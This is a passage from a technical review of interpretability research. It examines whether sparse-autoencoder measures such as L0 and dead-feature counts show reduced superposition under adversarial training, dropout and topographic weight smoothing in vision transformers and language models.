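Gorton and Lewis repeated the experiment with 100 concepts in 20 dimensions and a loss that weighted clean and attacked inputs equally. For inputs of the same sparsity, the adversarially trained networks stored fewer concepts per dimension. In the pair they compared in detail, average interference between concepts was about twice as high without adversarial training. But the adversarially trained networks were often more robust than expected from their level of superposition. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that some arrangements of overlapping directions are more vulnerable than others, and neither L0 nor the number of dead features measures the arrangement.

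Work on vision transformers gives some support to the link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained small vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the classifier. The classifier's weights give one direction per class, so the researchers could measure the overlap between classes without an SAE. An attack that makes the model classify a truck as a car also changes the scores of other classes, such as horse and ship. The overlaps predicted these changes well when the ten classes were stored in two dimensions (a correlation of 0.89), but the correlation fell to 0.16 with ten dimensions. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but that networks can be vulnerable without it.

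In transformers trained without the narrow layer, increasing weight decay, a regulariser that keeps weights small, reduced the number of directions needed to capture 95% of the variance from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. If the interference account is right, weight decay can increase overlap while adversarial training reduces it, so regularisers should not all be expected to affect superposition in the same way.

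### SAEs on robust convolutional networks

Nobody can count the concepts in a real network directly, so Gorton and Lewis used SAEs as a proxy. They took four versions of ResNet18, a convolutional network, trained on ImageNet. One was trained normally, and the other three were trained adversarially against attacks with a maximum length of 1, 3 or 5. Gorton and Lewis trained ReLU and TopK SAEs on the outputs of the network's four main stages. Each SAE had eight times as many features as its input had dimensions.

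The activations of the four versions had slightly different distributions, so Gorton and Lewis standardised each version's activations with its own mean and standard deviation. This was sensible because differences in scale or mean can shift the counts on their own.

With k set to 8, 16 or 32, the TopK SAEs reconstructed the activations of the more robust versions better. Gorton and Lewis take this as evidence of less superposition and say they can't think of any other change to the model that would lower the SAE's loss. But a lower effective rank could also lower it. If adversarial training concentrates the variance in fewer directions, k features can capture more of it, whether or not the model stores fewer concepts. Standardising the activations doesn't rule this out, because those directions need not line up with individual dimensions.

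Gorton and Lewis also compared L0 on clean and attacked images. If attacks work through interference, they should activate many overlapping features at once. The table gives average L0 over 100,000 images of each kind. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes the image in one step, while projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and is usually more effective.

| Layer | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
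|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 |
| layer1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
| layer2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
| layer3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 |
| layer4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 |

L0 is higher on attacked images in every layer measured. The increase under FGSM shrinks with depth, from almost 30% in the first two layers measured to 2% in the last, where PGD nearly triples L0. This fits the idea that an attacker can exploit interference at each layer and that the resulting errors carry over to the next.

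Another possible explanation for the increase is that an SAE trained on ordinary images activates extra features on any unfamiliar input. Random noise of the same size would be a useful control. The table also doesn't test the view's prediction that robust training lowers L0 on ordinary images, because it compares kinds of images rather than kinds of training.

### An effective number of features

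Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, turn SAE activations into a measure of superposition. They add up each feature's activations over all inputs and divide by the total for all features, which gives shares p₁, p₂ and so on. The effective number of features is

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

This is the formula for effective rank, applied to features instead of principal directions. Dividing F by the number of neurons in the layer gives ψ, and a ψ above 1 is interpreted as superposition.

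In the invented SAE from the first section, with eight features and five tokens, the five live features have total activations of 10.2, 0.7, 2.1, 1.5 and 0.4. Feature 1 has 68% of the total, so F is about 2.7, well below the number of live features. In one layer of the language model Pythia-70M, about 21,000 SAE features were active, and F was 5,600.

A weakness of F is that it can change with the size of the dictionary, even when the model and L0 stay the same. A larger dictionary often splits one feature into several narrower ones, for example "bird" into "songbird" and "seabird". Suppose two features replace feature 1 in the example, one firing on tokens 1 and 3 and the other on tokens 2, 4 and 5, with the same activations as before. L0 is still 2, but F rises from 2.7 to 4.4.

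Bereska and colleagues tested for splitting by training SAEs of increasing size on networks that solve a simple artificial task. F levelled off as the dictionary grew when the L1 coefficient λ was 0.1 or more, but kept growing when λ was 0.01. They warn that the absolute value of F depends on the SAE, and that researchers should only compare networks using identical SAE settings. Identical settings may still not be enough if a regulariser changes the scale of the activations, and the settings they list for their own comparisons don't include rescaling.

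The measure works in toy networks, where researchers can check it. F computed from SAE activations had a correlation of 0.94 with F computed from the networks' own weights. Bereska and colleagues then used the measure to study dropout, a common regulariser that switches off random neurons during training. Dropout reduced F by up to half in small networks. They suggest that dropout led the networks to copy each concept across several neurons, which protected it but left room for fewer concepts.

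Adversarial training had no such consistent effect. Bereska and colleagues trained simple fully connected networks, small convolutional networks and ResNet-18 on small-image datasets. When the networks had to distinguish only two classes, adversarial training raised F, at most doubling it. With ten classes, F often fell, by up to 60%. The effect also depended on network size. Networks with 8 hidden units lost effective features at every level of difficulty, while those with 512 gained them even with ten classes.

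They describe two regimes. In the scarcity regime, where the task is hard for the network's size, a robust network has to drop features, as the superposition argument predicts. In the abundance regime, it has room to add features that help defend it. ResNet-18 showed both patterns on ten-class CIFAR-10. F fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the late ones. In a version a quarter as wide, the increase in the late layers disappeared.

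These results conflict with a simple reading of Gorton and Lewis, who also used a ResNet18 and concluded that robust training reduces superposition. The two regimes might explain the conflict, since ImageNet has 1,000 classes and scarcity is more likely there for a network of this size. The studies also measured different things, so a robust network could have a higher F and still be easier to reconstruct with k features.

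Some of the increase in F may come from the attacked images rather than from adversarial training. Bereska and colleagues estimated the effect of training by pooling measurements on clean and attacked images, and attacked each network as strongly as it had been attacked in training. Attacked images raised L0 in Gorton and Lewis's ResNet18. If they also raise F, the pooled trend will overstate how much F grows with stronger adversarial training. Bereska and colleagues also plotted the clean images separately, and found that the gap between clean and attacked images varied unpredictably, from negligible to substantial.

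### Fewer concepts as the price of robustness

A fall in superposition should make a model easier to interpret, but it can come with a loss of concepts. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, used the same toy networks as Gorton and Lewis and counted a concept as dropped if its column of W was almost zero. Adversarially trained networks dropped more concepts than ordinary ones at all four sparsity levels he tested.

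He also reports that superposition and "representational power" fall together. This is true by definition, since he measures representational power as the sum of the squared entries of W, and superposition as that sum divided by the number of dimensions. More importantly, he finds that the sum falls because the networks stop representing some concepts entirely, rather than representing them all in directions that interfere less.

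To find out which concepts disappear, Elimadi made 30 of the 100 concepts strong by multiplying their values by 6, and the other 70 weak by multiplying theirs by 0.2. The strong concepts represent robust patterns, which survive an attack. The weak ones represent non-robust patterns, which predict the right answer on clean inputs but are easy to disrupt. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak concepts at every sparsity level, while the ordinary network dropped none at the two highest levels.

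The result is clean partly because the set-up nearly guarantees it. At the highest sparsity level, a weak concept has a value of about 0.19 when it is present, while the attack has a length of about 0.9, which is more than enough to erase or fake any weak concept. Real patterns are unlikely to divide so neatly. Elimadi also limited the main experiments to sparsity levels between 0.78 and 0.90, where the adversarially trained network consistently dropped more concepts. At the excluded extremes, both kinds of network drop most concepts or none.

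If real models behave this way, a lower L0 or a larger share of unused features after regularisation could mean the model has lost information. Researchers would have to check what the model can no longer do before calling the change a simplification.

### What happens in transformers

The comparisons of robust and ordinary training so far come from toy, fully connected and convolutional networks. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) compared the two in a transformer, though it was a language model rather than a vision model. He continued training GPT-2 small on a billion tokens, once normally and once with attacks on its token embeddings. He then trained BatchTopK SAEs on the residual stream entering the eighth block, with 12,288 features and an average L0 of 32.

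Reconstruction error was 2.65% lower for the robust model, a small difference but consistent across three SAEs per model. Elimadi also had both models complete test sentences like "Anna and Ben went out, and Ben gave a book to" with the right name, and counted the distinct features that fired at the relevant positions. The robust model used 1,196 features and the ordinary one 1,612, although both completed more than 99% of the sentences correctly. This count is different from L0, which was the same for both models by design.

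The dead features did not follow the prediction, since neither model's main SAE had any and no other SAE had more than one. So a model can look simpler by two SAE measures without leaving any of the dictionary unused. A dictionary of 12,288 features may be too small to show the effect if both models hold more concepts than that. Simon and colleagues found the opposite mismatch in ESM3, where centring alone brought many dead features back.

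Elimadi looked for confirmation that didn't depend on SAEs. He measured how quickly the variance of the activations falls off from the largest principal direction to the smallest, and found that it generally fell off faster in more robust models. This shows a change in the activations themselves. But the same change in geometry could improve reconstruction without any reduction in superposition, so the result is consistent with both explanations.

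The robust model did worse on a second task, predicting a later year than the one in the prompt, where its score fell from 0.671 to 0.442. This fits the idea that robust models drop some of what they represent, though Elimadi didn't identify any lost concepts.

Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test for vision transformers in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*. They fine-tuned Google's ViT-B/16 on 10,000 ImageNet images, blurred or covered in random noise, training a separate model for each type and strength of corruption. The model trained on the strongest blur classified 75% of new blurred images correctly, compared with 65% for the original model. Training on blur didn't help with noise, or vice versa.

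They trained ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs on the output of the second-to-last layer, using both clean and corrupted images. For each patch, they computed the cosine similarity between the SAE's activations on the clean image and on its blurred copy. The similarities should have risen if fine-tuning had made the features less sensitive to blur, but the distributions for the original and fine-tuned models were nearly identical with both types of SAE. They conclude that the improvement may not depend on fundamental changes in what the model represents.

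This is evidence against the idea that any training for robustness reorganises a transformer's concepts. It is weaker evidence against the superposition argument, which concerns worst-case attacks. An attacker computes a change to the image that exploits a particular network's overlapping directions, while a blur is the same for every network, so training on blurred images creates no particular pressure to reduce the overlap.

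The similarity measure could also miss the changes that the view predicts. Gao, Agarwal and colleagues didn't compare L0 or the number of dead features between the models. If the fine-tuned model had dropped half its concepts and the rest responded to blur as before, the similarities could have stayed the same. They also compared patch tokens, whereas the model's classifier uses the CLS token. Only one block after the second-to-last layer can carry information from the patches to the CLS token, so much of the improvement may already be in the CLS token at that layer.

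## The view that the counts say little on their own

A sceptic can accept that L0 or the number of dead features changed but doubt that the change matters. Researchers often choose L0 themselves, and an SAE with good counts can have the wrong features. On this view, the counts alone can't show whether a regulariser made a transformer easier to interpret.

### L0 as a setting

Researchers set L0 directly in a TopK SAE, while in a ReLU SAE it depends on the penalty λ and the scale of the activations.

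Suppose a regulariser doubles every activation vector and changes nothing else, and the researcher keeps the same λ. If the SAE's biases double too, so do z and x̂, and the loss becomes

‖2x − 2x̂‖² + λ‖2z‖₁ = 4(‖x − x̂‖² + (λ/2)‖z‖₁)

The factor of 4 doesn't change which weights are best, so training on the doubled activations is equivalent to training on the original ones with half the penalty.

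For example, suppose λ is 0.4 and five concepts contribute 0.08, 0.12, 0.15, 0.3 and 1 to a token in perpendicular directions. The SAE sets every contribution below λ/2 = 0.2 to zero, so two features fire. Doubling the contributions gives 0.16, 0.24, 0.3, 0.6 and 2, so four features fire. L0 has doubled, although the token contains the same five concepts in the same proportions.

Real differences in scale can be much larger than this. If Gu and colleagues' SAEs captured about the same share of the variance in DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, the reconstruction errors on bird photographs imply that DINOv3's activations vary about 15 times as much in length. With ReLU SAEs and a shared λ, this difference would act like a penalty 15 times weaker for DINOv3.

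Rescaling each model's activations to the same average length removes this problem, and so does using a TopK SAE, but the researcher still has to decide what L0 should be.

### When L0 is too low

SAE researchers usually treat the choice of L0 as a trade-off, in which a lower L0 gives a simpler description but a worse reconstruction. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue that there is a correct L0, and that an SAE with a lower L0 than this learns the wrong features.

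They tested this on synthetic activations made from known concepts. In the smallest experiment, five concepts had perpendicular directions and each was present 40% of the time, so the true L0 was 2. One concept tended to occur with each of the other four, which were otherwise unrelated. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions. They then initialized an SAE to the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8. Training moved it away from that solution, and the features for the other four concepts each picked up a component of the concept they tended to occur with.

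Suppose, for example, that concepts A and B each add a vector of length 1, in perpendicular directions, and the SAE can use only one feature per token. With the correct dictionary, the squared error is 0 on tokens with A alone and 1 on tokens with both, since the SAE must leave one concept out. Tilting the feature for A towards B, from (1, 0) to (0.96, 0.28), cuts the error on tokens with both to 0.46 and raises the error on tokens with A alone to only 0.08. This lowers the total error if tokens with both are more than about a seventh as common as tokens with A alone, and a smaller tilt lowers it even when they are rarer.

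When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the correlations negative, the four features picked up a negative component of the shared concept instead. They give the example of a feature for French poetry that contains a negative component of the Harry Potter concept, because the two rarely occur together.

A larger experiment had 50 concepts in 100 dimensions, with random correlations. The reported true L0 is 11, although the listed frequencies add up to about 9.9. At an L0 of 11, the SAE learned every concept. At 18 it mixed some of them but still got many right, while at 5 every feature was affected.

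The SAE with an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with the correct dictionary, limited to the same L0, had an error of 4.88. A researcher who chose between them by reconstruction error would therefore reject the correct one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the error, so gradient descent moves away from it wherever training starts.

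Gorton and Lewis inferred less superposition in robust networks from better reconstruction at k between 8 and 32. This inference is weaker because those values of k may be too low. If they are, part of the improvement could come from stronger correlations between concepts in the robust networks, which would make mixing those concepts more effective.

### Finding a suitable L0

Nobody knows the true L0 of a real model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indirect sign. Features that mix in the same concepts point in more similar directions. They therefore take the absolute cosine similarity between every pair of decoder columns and average it:

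c = average of |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)| over all pairs of features

The researcher trains SAEs with a range of L0 values and looks for the value that gives the lowest c. In the 50-concept experiment, c was lowest at the true L0.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tried the method on two language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, with 32,768 features per SAE. c rose sharply as L0 fell below about 200. SAEs with an L0 just above 200 also did best on a benchmark of over 100 classification tasks, in which a simple classifier may use only a few features. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, which the two researchers think is too low.

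The method is better at ruling out L0 values that are too low than at finding the best one. On one layer of Gemma, c was nearly flat over a wide range of L0. There may not be a single best value. At an L0 of 750, some features seemed to become purer while others became more mixed, which suggests that L0 was too low for some and too high for others.

An SAE with the correct L0 can still miss most of the true concepts. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) packed 3,200 synthetic concepts into 100 dimensions, with 20 present at a time, and gave SAEs the matching size and L0. When all concepts were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, but a BatchTopK SAE recovered only 3, even though it explained about 67% of the variance. With more realistic frequencies, the TopK SAE recovered 43% and the other designs 7% to 9%. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's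 main experiments were much easier because their concepts were all perpendicular to one another.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test vision transformers, but their result is consistent with the mixed features that Joseph and colleagues saw in CLIP at k = 64 and k = 128. It also makes comparisons at a fixed k harder to interpret. If a regulariser reduces the number of concepts in each patch from 150 to 100, k = 100 would suit the regularised transformer but be too low for the ordinary one. The features would then look cleaner after regularisation partly because k matched the number of concepts per patch.

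### Dense features that do real work

L0 can also be high because some features fire very often. A feature that fires on 30% of tokens adds 0.3 to L0, as much as 300 features that each fire on 0.1%. Researchers have often suspected that these dense features are a fault of training, and some have added penalties to remove them.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, argue against this, using language models, mainly Gemma 2 2B. They call a feature dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens. They took activations from a late layer, removed the directions spanned by an SAE's dense features, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had far fewer dense features. When they instead removed the directions spanned by an equal number of non-dense features, dense features appeared again. Training for longer didn't reduce the number of dense features.

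Many dense features come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. This makes sense because a feature's activation can't be negative, so an SAE needs two features to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. If such a quantity matters on every token, one of the two may be active almost all the time.

Sun and colleagues found plausible functions for some of the dense features. Some track how far a token is from the start of its sentence or paragraph, which a language model needs at every token. In the last layer, 21 of the dense features, about a fifth, promote or suppress next tokens that begin with a particular letter. Another pair tracks how uncertain the model is about the next token, and removing it from the activations makes the model's predictions more confident.

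The evidence is stronger for these features than for dense features in general. The removal experiment shows that dense features depend on something in the activations, but a constant offset would produce the same result. In Bird-MAE, such an offset had little effect on later computation. Sun and colleagues explain less than half of the dense features they found, and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse ones.

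A vision transformer could also have useful dense features, such as ones that track a patch's position in the image. A regulariser that raised L0 by strengthening such a signal would not make the model harder to interpret. To check for this, researchers would need each feature's firing rate as well as the sum of those rates.

### Better features with more dead ones

If the counts measured interpretability, the two should improve together. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini, 2026) provides the best test of this in vision models. The researchers left the vision models unchanged and added a penalty to the loss of TopK SAEs, so any difference in the results comes from the SAE.

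They compared two penalties. Both act on a, the vector of feature activations after the ReLU but before TopK discards any:

off-support penalty = ‖a − z‖₁

ratio penalty = ‖a‖₁ / ‖a‖₂

The off-support penalty reduces the activations that TopK discards, so training makes each feature respond strongly or hardly at all. The ratio penalty concentrates the total activation in fewer features. The square of the ratio is roughly the effective number of active features. Four activations of 1 give a value of 4, while activations of 10, 1, 1 and 1 give about 1.6.

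Jacquier and colleagues measured interpretability with a monosemanticity score that Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. For each feature it is

score = Σ wᵢwⱼsᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢwⱼ, summed over all pairs of images

where wᵢ is the feature's activation on image i, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between the two images' embeddings. If a feature has activations of 1, 1 and 0.5 on three images, and the similarity is 0.9 between the first two and 0.3 for the other pairs, the score is 0.6.

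They trained SAEs with 8,192 features on whole-image embeddings from CLIP, SigLIP 2 and a vision transformer trained on labelled images (ViT-L/16), using two image collections and three values of k. The table gives the results for k = 64, averaged over three runs. Each entry shows the mean monosemanticity score followed by the number of dead features.

| Encoder | Images | No penalty | Off-support penalty | Ratio penalty |
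|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | ImageNet | 0.464 (4 dead) | 0.505 (1) | 0.483 (12) |
| CLIP | Open Images | 0.386 (2) | 0.424 (1) | 0.401 (10) |
| SigLIP 2 | ImageNet | 0.576 (200) | 0.591 (158) | 0.575 (238) |
| SigLIP 2 | Open Images | 0.519 (140) | 0.545 (83) | 0.522 (254) |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet | 0.239 (0) | 0.309 (0) | 0.289 (0) |
| ViT-L/16 | Open Images | 0.129 (0) | 0.217 (0) | 0.195 (1) |

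The off-support penalty raised the score in all 18 combinations of encoder, images and k, and the ratio penalty raised it in 16. The off-support penalty lowered the number of dead features in eight combinations and raised it in two, while the ratio penalty raised it in 13 and never lowered it. On Open Images with SigLIP 2 and k = 64, the ratio penalty added 114 dead features, but the score still rose slightly.

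The off-support penalty produced its largest gain on ImageNet with ViT-L/16 and k = 32, where it raised the score from 0.346 to 0.474. No SAE in that comparison had a dead feature, so the dead count can't explain this gain. L0 can't explain the gains either, because k was the same with and without the penalty.

Jacquier and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty to maximise this score on validation images, so the improvement is partly a result of tuning. But they measured the improvement on separate test images, and a second measure also improved. This was the share of a feature's total activation that came from its most common ImageNet class. For ViT-L/16 with k = 32, the average share rose from 42% to 55% with the off-support penalty and to 48% with the ratio penalty.

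The dead counts depended heavily on one detail of the loss. Both penalties apply only to features that fire on at least one image in the training batch. Other features get no gradient from the reconstruction loss, so a penalty would only push them down. When Jacquier and colleagues dropped this restriction and trained on the same CLIP embeddings of Open Images with k = 32, the number of dead features under the off-support penalty rose from 40 to 2,514, or 31% of the dictionary.

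Monosemanticity scores are more comparable within an encoder than between encoders, because Jacquier and colleagues used each encoder's own embeddings to compare images. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) reports that the score is inflated for encoders whose embeddings cluster in similar directions, since all images look alike in such embeddings. In the table, SigLIP 2 has the most dead features and the highest scores, while ViT-L/16 has almost no dead features and the lowest scores, but this doesn't mean that dead features are good for interpretability.

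The score also seems to be higher when k is low. For CLIP on ImageNet, raising k from 32 to 128 cut dead features from 22 to 2 but lowered the score from 0.498 to 0.424. This can be consistent with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's finding that a low L0 makes features worse, because the mixing they describe involves concepts that occur together, and a dictionary with such features can score well without being correct. For example, a feature that mixes "bird" with "branch" will mostly fire on similar photographs, even though its direction matches neither concept.

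### Random networks and random dictionaries

A more basic check is to run an SAE on an untrained network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained TopK SAEs with k = 32 on trained Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models with random weights.

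A language model described what each feature responds to, and the feature was scored on how well that description predicted where it fired. Features from trained and random networks often got similar scores, especially in the larger models. Explained variance was often similar too. When the trained models received random noise in place of words, as a control, the scores fell to near chance.

An SAE can find sparse features in a random network because text is sparse before any network processes it. Suppose a token's vector is x = Dz, where z lists a few active concepts and D holds their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The directions change, but the same few concepts are active, so an SAE can still find them. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks with nonlinear layers can make their inputs look sparser, though they don't settle which effect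 matters more.

The usual scores did not capture a difference between the features of random and trained networks. In random networks, features tended to fire on one or a few particular tokens at every depth. Features in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens, which suggests more abstract concepts.

If an SAE can reconstruct a random network's activations as well as a trained network's at the same L0, good reconstruction may reflect the data rather than what the model learned, which is a problem for anyone who uses SAEs to measure superposition. Images also have sparse structure, since few possible objects appear in any one patch, but Heap and colleagues tested only language models. For a regularised vision transformer, the obvious control would be to randomise the weights of both it and its unregularised counterpart, keeping the size of the weights the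 same, and train the same SAEs again. If the difference in L0 or dead features remained, it would not depend on the concepts that the transformers had learned.

Korznikov and colleagues instead randomised part of the SAE, using a trained Gemma 2 2B. They fixed either the encoder or the decoder at its random starting values or, in a milder version, let each decoder column move only slightly from its starting direction. At an L0 of 160, 0.1% of features were dead in the fully trained SAE, compared with 0.5% with a fixed decoder and 1% with a fixed encoder. Judged by L0 and the share of dead features, the partly random SAEs looked healthy.

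With BatchTopK, the mild version scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. Both strict versions explained much less of the variance, and in the one with a fixed encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. Explained variance was therefore better than the dead count at detecting a random dictionary, though it did not detect the wrong dictionaries in the synthetic experiment.

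Korznikov and colleagues also compared Joseph and colleagues' CLIP SAEs with completely random ones by looking at the images that activated each feature. Some trained features in two of the four layers had clearer meanings, but many in the other two were ambiguous. They give no scores for this comparison, so it is only weak evidence about vision.

### What a large dead share still costs

These results show that a low dead count is poor evidence of good features, but not that a high one is harmless. The SAEs in Jacquier and colleagues' main comparison each had at most 260 dead features, about 3% of the dictionary, which left at least 7,932 live. If 90% were dead, only 819 would be live, however good those were.

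Reducing a large share of dead features has helped in practice. Simon and colleagues did this with mean-centring, which recovered many more biological concepts from ESM3 and raised monosemanticity scores on DINOv3. The sceptical view is therefore much more convincing when the share of dead features rises from 1% to 3% than when it rises from 5% to 80%.

L0 may not always be arbitrary. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained JumpReLU SAEs on their 50-concept data, L0 stayed near the true value over a wide range of penalties. If that also happened in vision transformers, a difference in L0 between two of them could reflect a real difference between the models, as long as the researcher had matched the scale of their activations. It is uncertain whether it does happen there, because the concepts in that experiment were perpendicular and real concepts overlap.

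## Spatial smoothing of weights as a test of the rival readings

Suppose a regulariser lowers L0 and raises the number of dead features. Three tests help decide between the views. The first is whether the change remains after researchers correct for the mean and rank of each transformer's activations. If the geometry view is right, it shouldn't. The second is whether the change merely follows accuracy, since regularisers often reduce accuracy slightly, and a slightly worse model might give different counts whatever made it worse. The third is whether the features become clearer. If the model has become less entangled, as the storage view suggests, its features should be easier to interpret, and a sceptic would want to see that before giving weight to the counts.

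In *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026) trained vision transformers with and without a penalty that encourages neighbouring units to have similar weights. With the strongest penalty, L0 fell by 11% and the share of dead features rose 19-fold. They take this as a sign of reduced superposition, though they call the L0 evidence suggestive.

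### Why give a network a layout

Neurons that do similar things tend to sit close together in the brain. The visual cortex, for example, has regions that respond mainly to faces, bodies or scenes. In an artificial network, the order of the units in a layer is arbitrary. In *TopoNets*, Deb, Deb and Murty (2025) wanted to impose a brain-like layout on these units, partly to model the brain better and partly to make networks more compact. They cite the theory that brains evolved to save energy by keeping connections short and pruning unneeded ones.

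Their loss, TopoLoss, places a layer's output units on a two-dimensional sheet. Each input then has a map of weights on the sheet, with one weight per output unit. They blur each map by shrinking it threefold in both directions and enlarging it again, and reward similarity between the map and its blurred copy:

L_topo = −(1/N) Σ cos(Cᵢ, Cᵢ′)

Here Cᵢ is the map for input i, Cᵢ′ is its blurred copy and N is the number of maps. The total training loss is the ordinary loss plus this one multiplied by a strength τ.

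Deb and colleagues trained convolutional networks, a vision transformer and two small language models this way. Their ResNet-18 developed regions for faces, bodies and scenes, and their networks lost less performance than ordinary ones when the researchers set small weights to zero. But the ResNet-18's ImageNet accuracy was about 7 points lower when they applied the loss to every convolutional layer in its main blocks, and about 3 points lower when they applied it in only eight places.

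Ranka and colleagues also call their penalty TopoLoss, but it has a different form:

L_topo = α Σ ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖², summed over pairs of adjacent units

The vector wᵢ holds the weights of unit i, and α sets the strength of the penalty. They present this as the method of *TopoNets*, which they credit to Khosla, Murty, Tuckute and Kanwisher, though only Murty is among its authors. The formula also differs, which matters more. *TopoNets* uses cosine similarity, which ignores the size of the weights. Halving every weight cuts the squared-difference penalty to a quarter, so a network could lower that penalty just by having smaller weights.

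The weights in the smoothed layers in fact grew, by 27% on average at the strongest setting. This can happen because the penalty depends only on differences between neighbours, so neighbours can grow together without increasing it. Still, results for one penalty may not carry over to the other. The two studies also smoothed different parts of the transformer. Deb and colleagues smoothed the last linear map of each feed-forward block, while Ranka and colleagues smoothed the attention projection, the matrix that combines the results of the attention heads.

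### Nine transformers

Ranka and colleagues trained nine copies of ViT-S/16, a small vision transformer with 12 layers, 384 dimensions and patches 16 pixels wide, on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet with about 127,000 training images. Three copies had no penalty, three had α = 0.1 and three had α = 1.0. They applied the penalty to the attention projection in every layer, apparently with its 384 output units arranged on a 16 by 24 grid. They then trained one SAE per model on the output of this projection in layer 6.

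| | No penalty | α = 0.1 | α = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 61.2% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| L0 | 1,273.9 | 1,306.4 | 1,133.8 |
| Dead features | 0.2% | no significant change | 3.8% |
| Directions for 95% of the variance | 166.7 | 158.3 | 142.3 |
| Monosemanticity of neurons | 0.234 | 0.235 | 0.236 |
| Patching ratio | 1.68 | 2.27 | 2.79 |

The fall in L0 at α = 1.0 is too large to be explained by random seeds. L0 had a standard deviation of 15.0 across the three unpenalised models and 3.2 across the three with the strongest penalty. However, L0 was slightly higher with the weak penalty than with no penalty, which contradicts a caption in the paper saying that L0 "decreases monotonically" with α. The threshold between 0.1 and 1.0 proposed in the paper's text fits the numbers better.

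The last row of the table comes from a test of how much particular neurons affect the model's output. For each of 20 classes, Ranka and colleagues found the 16 neurons that respond most to that class. They copied those neurons' activations from an image of the class into an image of another class and measured how much the output scores changed. The patching ratio is this change divided by the change from copying the activations of 16 random neurons.

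The ratio rises clearly with α, but comparing the three seeds gives p = 0.082, which is weak evidence. The p-value falls below 0.0001 only in a test that treats 60 combinations of class and seed as separate cases, even though these come from three models per setting. The 16 neurons also form only a loose cluster. Their average distance on the grid was 9.95 at α = 1.0 and 10.60 without the penalty, compared with 10.62 for randomly chosen neurons.

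### An SAE with most of its features active

The method section describes a TopK SAE with k = 32 and 2,048 features. Its L0 can't exceed 32, so it can't have produced an L0 of 1,274.

The more likely source is an SAE in an appendix, which Ranka and colleagues used to repeat their monosemanticity test. It has 1,536 features, four times the number of dimensions, and an L1 penalty coefficient of 0.005. On 25,000 training images, its L0 was 1,304 without smoothing, 1,316 at α = 0.1 and 1,189 at α = 1.0. These values are close to those in the main results, which also rise at α = 0.1.

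TinyViT, a smaller 4-layer model in the same study, also fits this explanation. It has 128 dimensions, so an SAE four times as wide would have 512 features. The reported L0 is between 435 and 445, which is possible with 512 features but not with k = 32.

This remains an inference, because the paper doesn't state which SAE gave the main counts. The front page of the project's code repository, IvLabs' *TopoSAE*, lists the same results but doesn't identify the SAE either. The analysis scripts in the repository should show which one was used.

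If the inference is right, the average token activates 83% of the dictionary without smoothing and 74% at α = 1.0. The SAE uses about 1,274 active features to describe a 384-dimensional vector, or about 1,134 after smoothing. The CLIP SAEs of Joseph and colleagues also had more active features than dimensions in many layers, but those features made up only around 2% of a much larger dictionary. This SAE's activations are hardly sparse, so L0 can't be read as the number of concepts in a patch.

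The number of dead features would rise from about 3 to about 58. If the additional 55 had fired as often as the average feature, they would have contributed about 46 to L0, a third of the total drop of 140. The other two-thirds come from live features firing less often, on 77% of tokens instead of 83%.

### Specialised features or wasted ones?

Ranka and colleagues interpret fewer active features and more dead ones as signs of "sparser, more specialised representations". On the training view, dead features are waste, and Jacquier and colleagues follow that convention by treating a lower dead count as better in their own results. They would therefore count the rise from 3 to 58 dead features as a defect, although Ranka and colleagues count it as an improvement.

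The definition of "dead" makes it harder to decide between the rival readings. Ranka and colleagues count a feature as dead if it fires on less than 0.1% of tokens. With 100 equally common classes, each class appears in 1% of images. A feature for the ears of one dog breed might fire on 5% of the patches in those images, or 0.05% of all tokens, and would count as dead. In a dictionary where the typical feature fires on about three-quarters of tokens, such a feature could be one of the few that represent anything specific.

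Some of the 58 may therefore be specialised. But if they never fire, they represent nothing, and on the storage view this means at most that the model had nothing left for them to represent. Separating the features that never fire from those that fire rarely, and looking at the images that activate the second group, would show which description is right.

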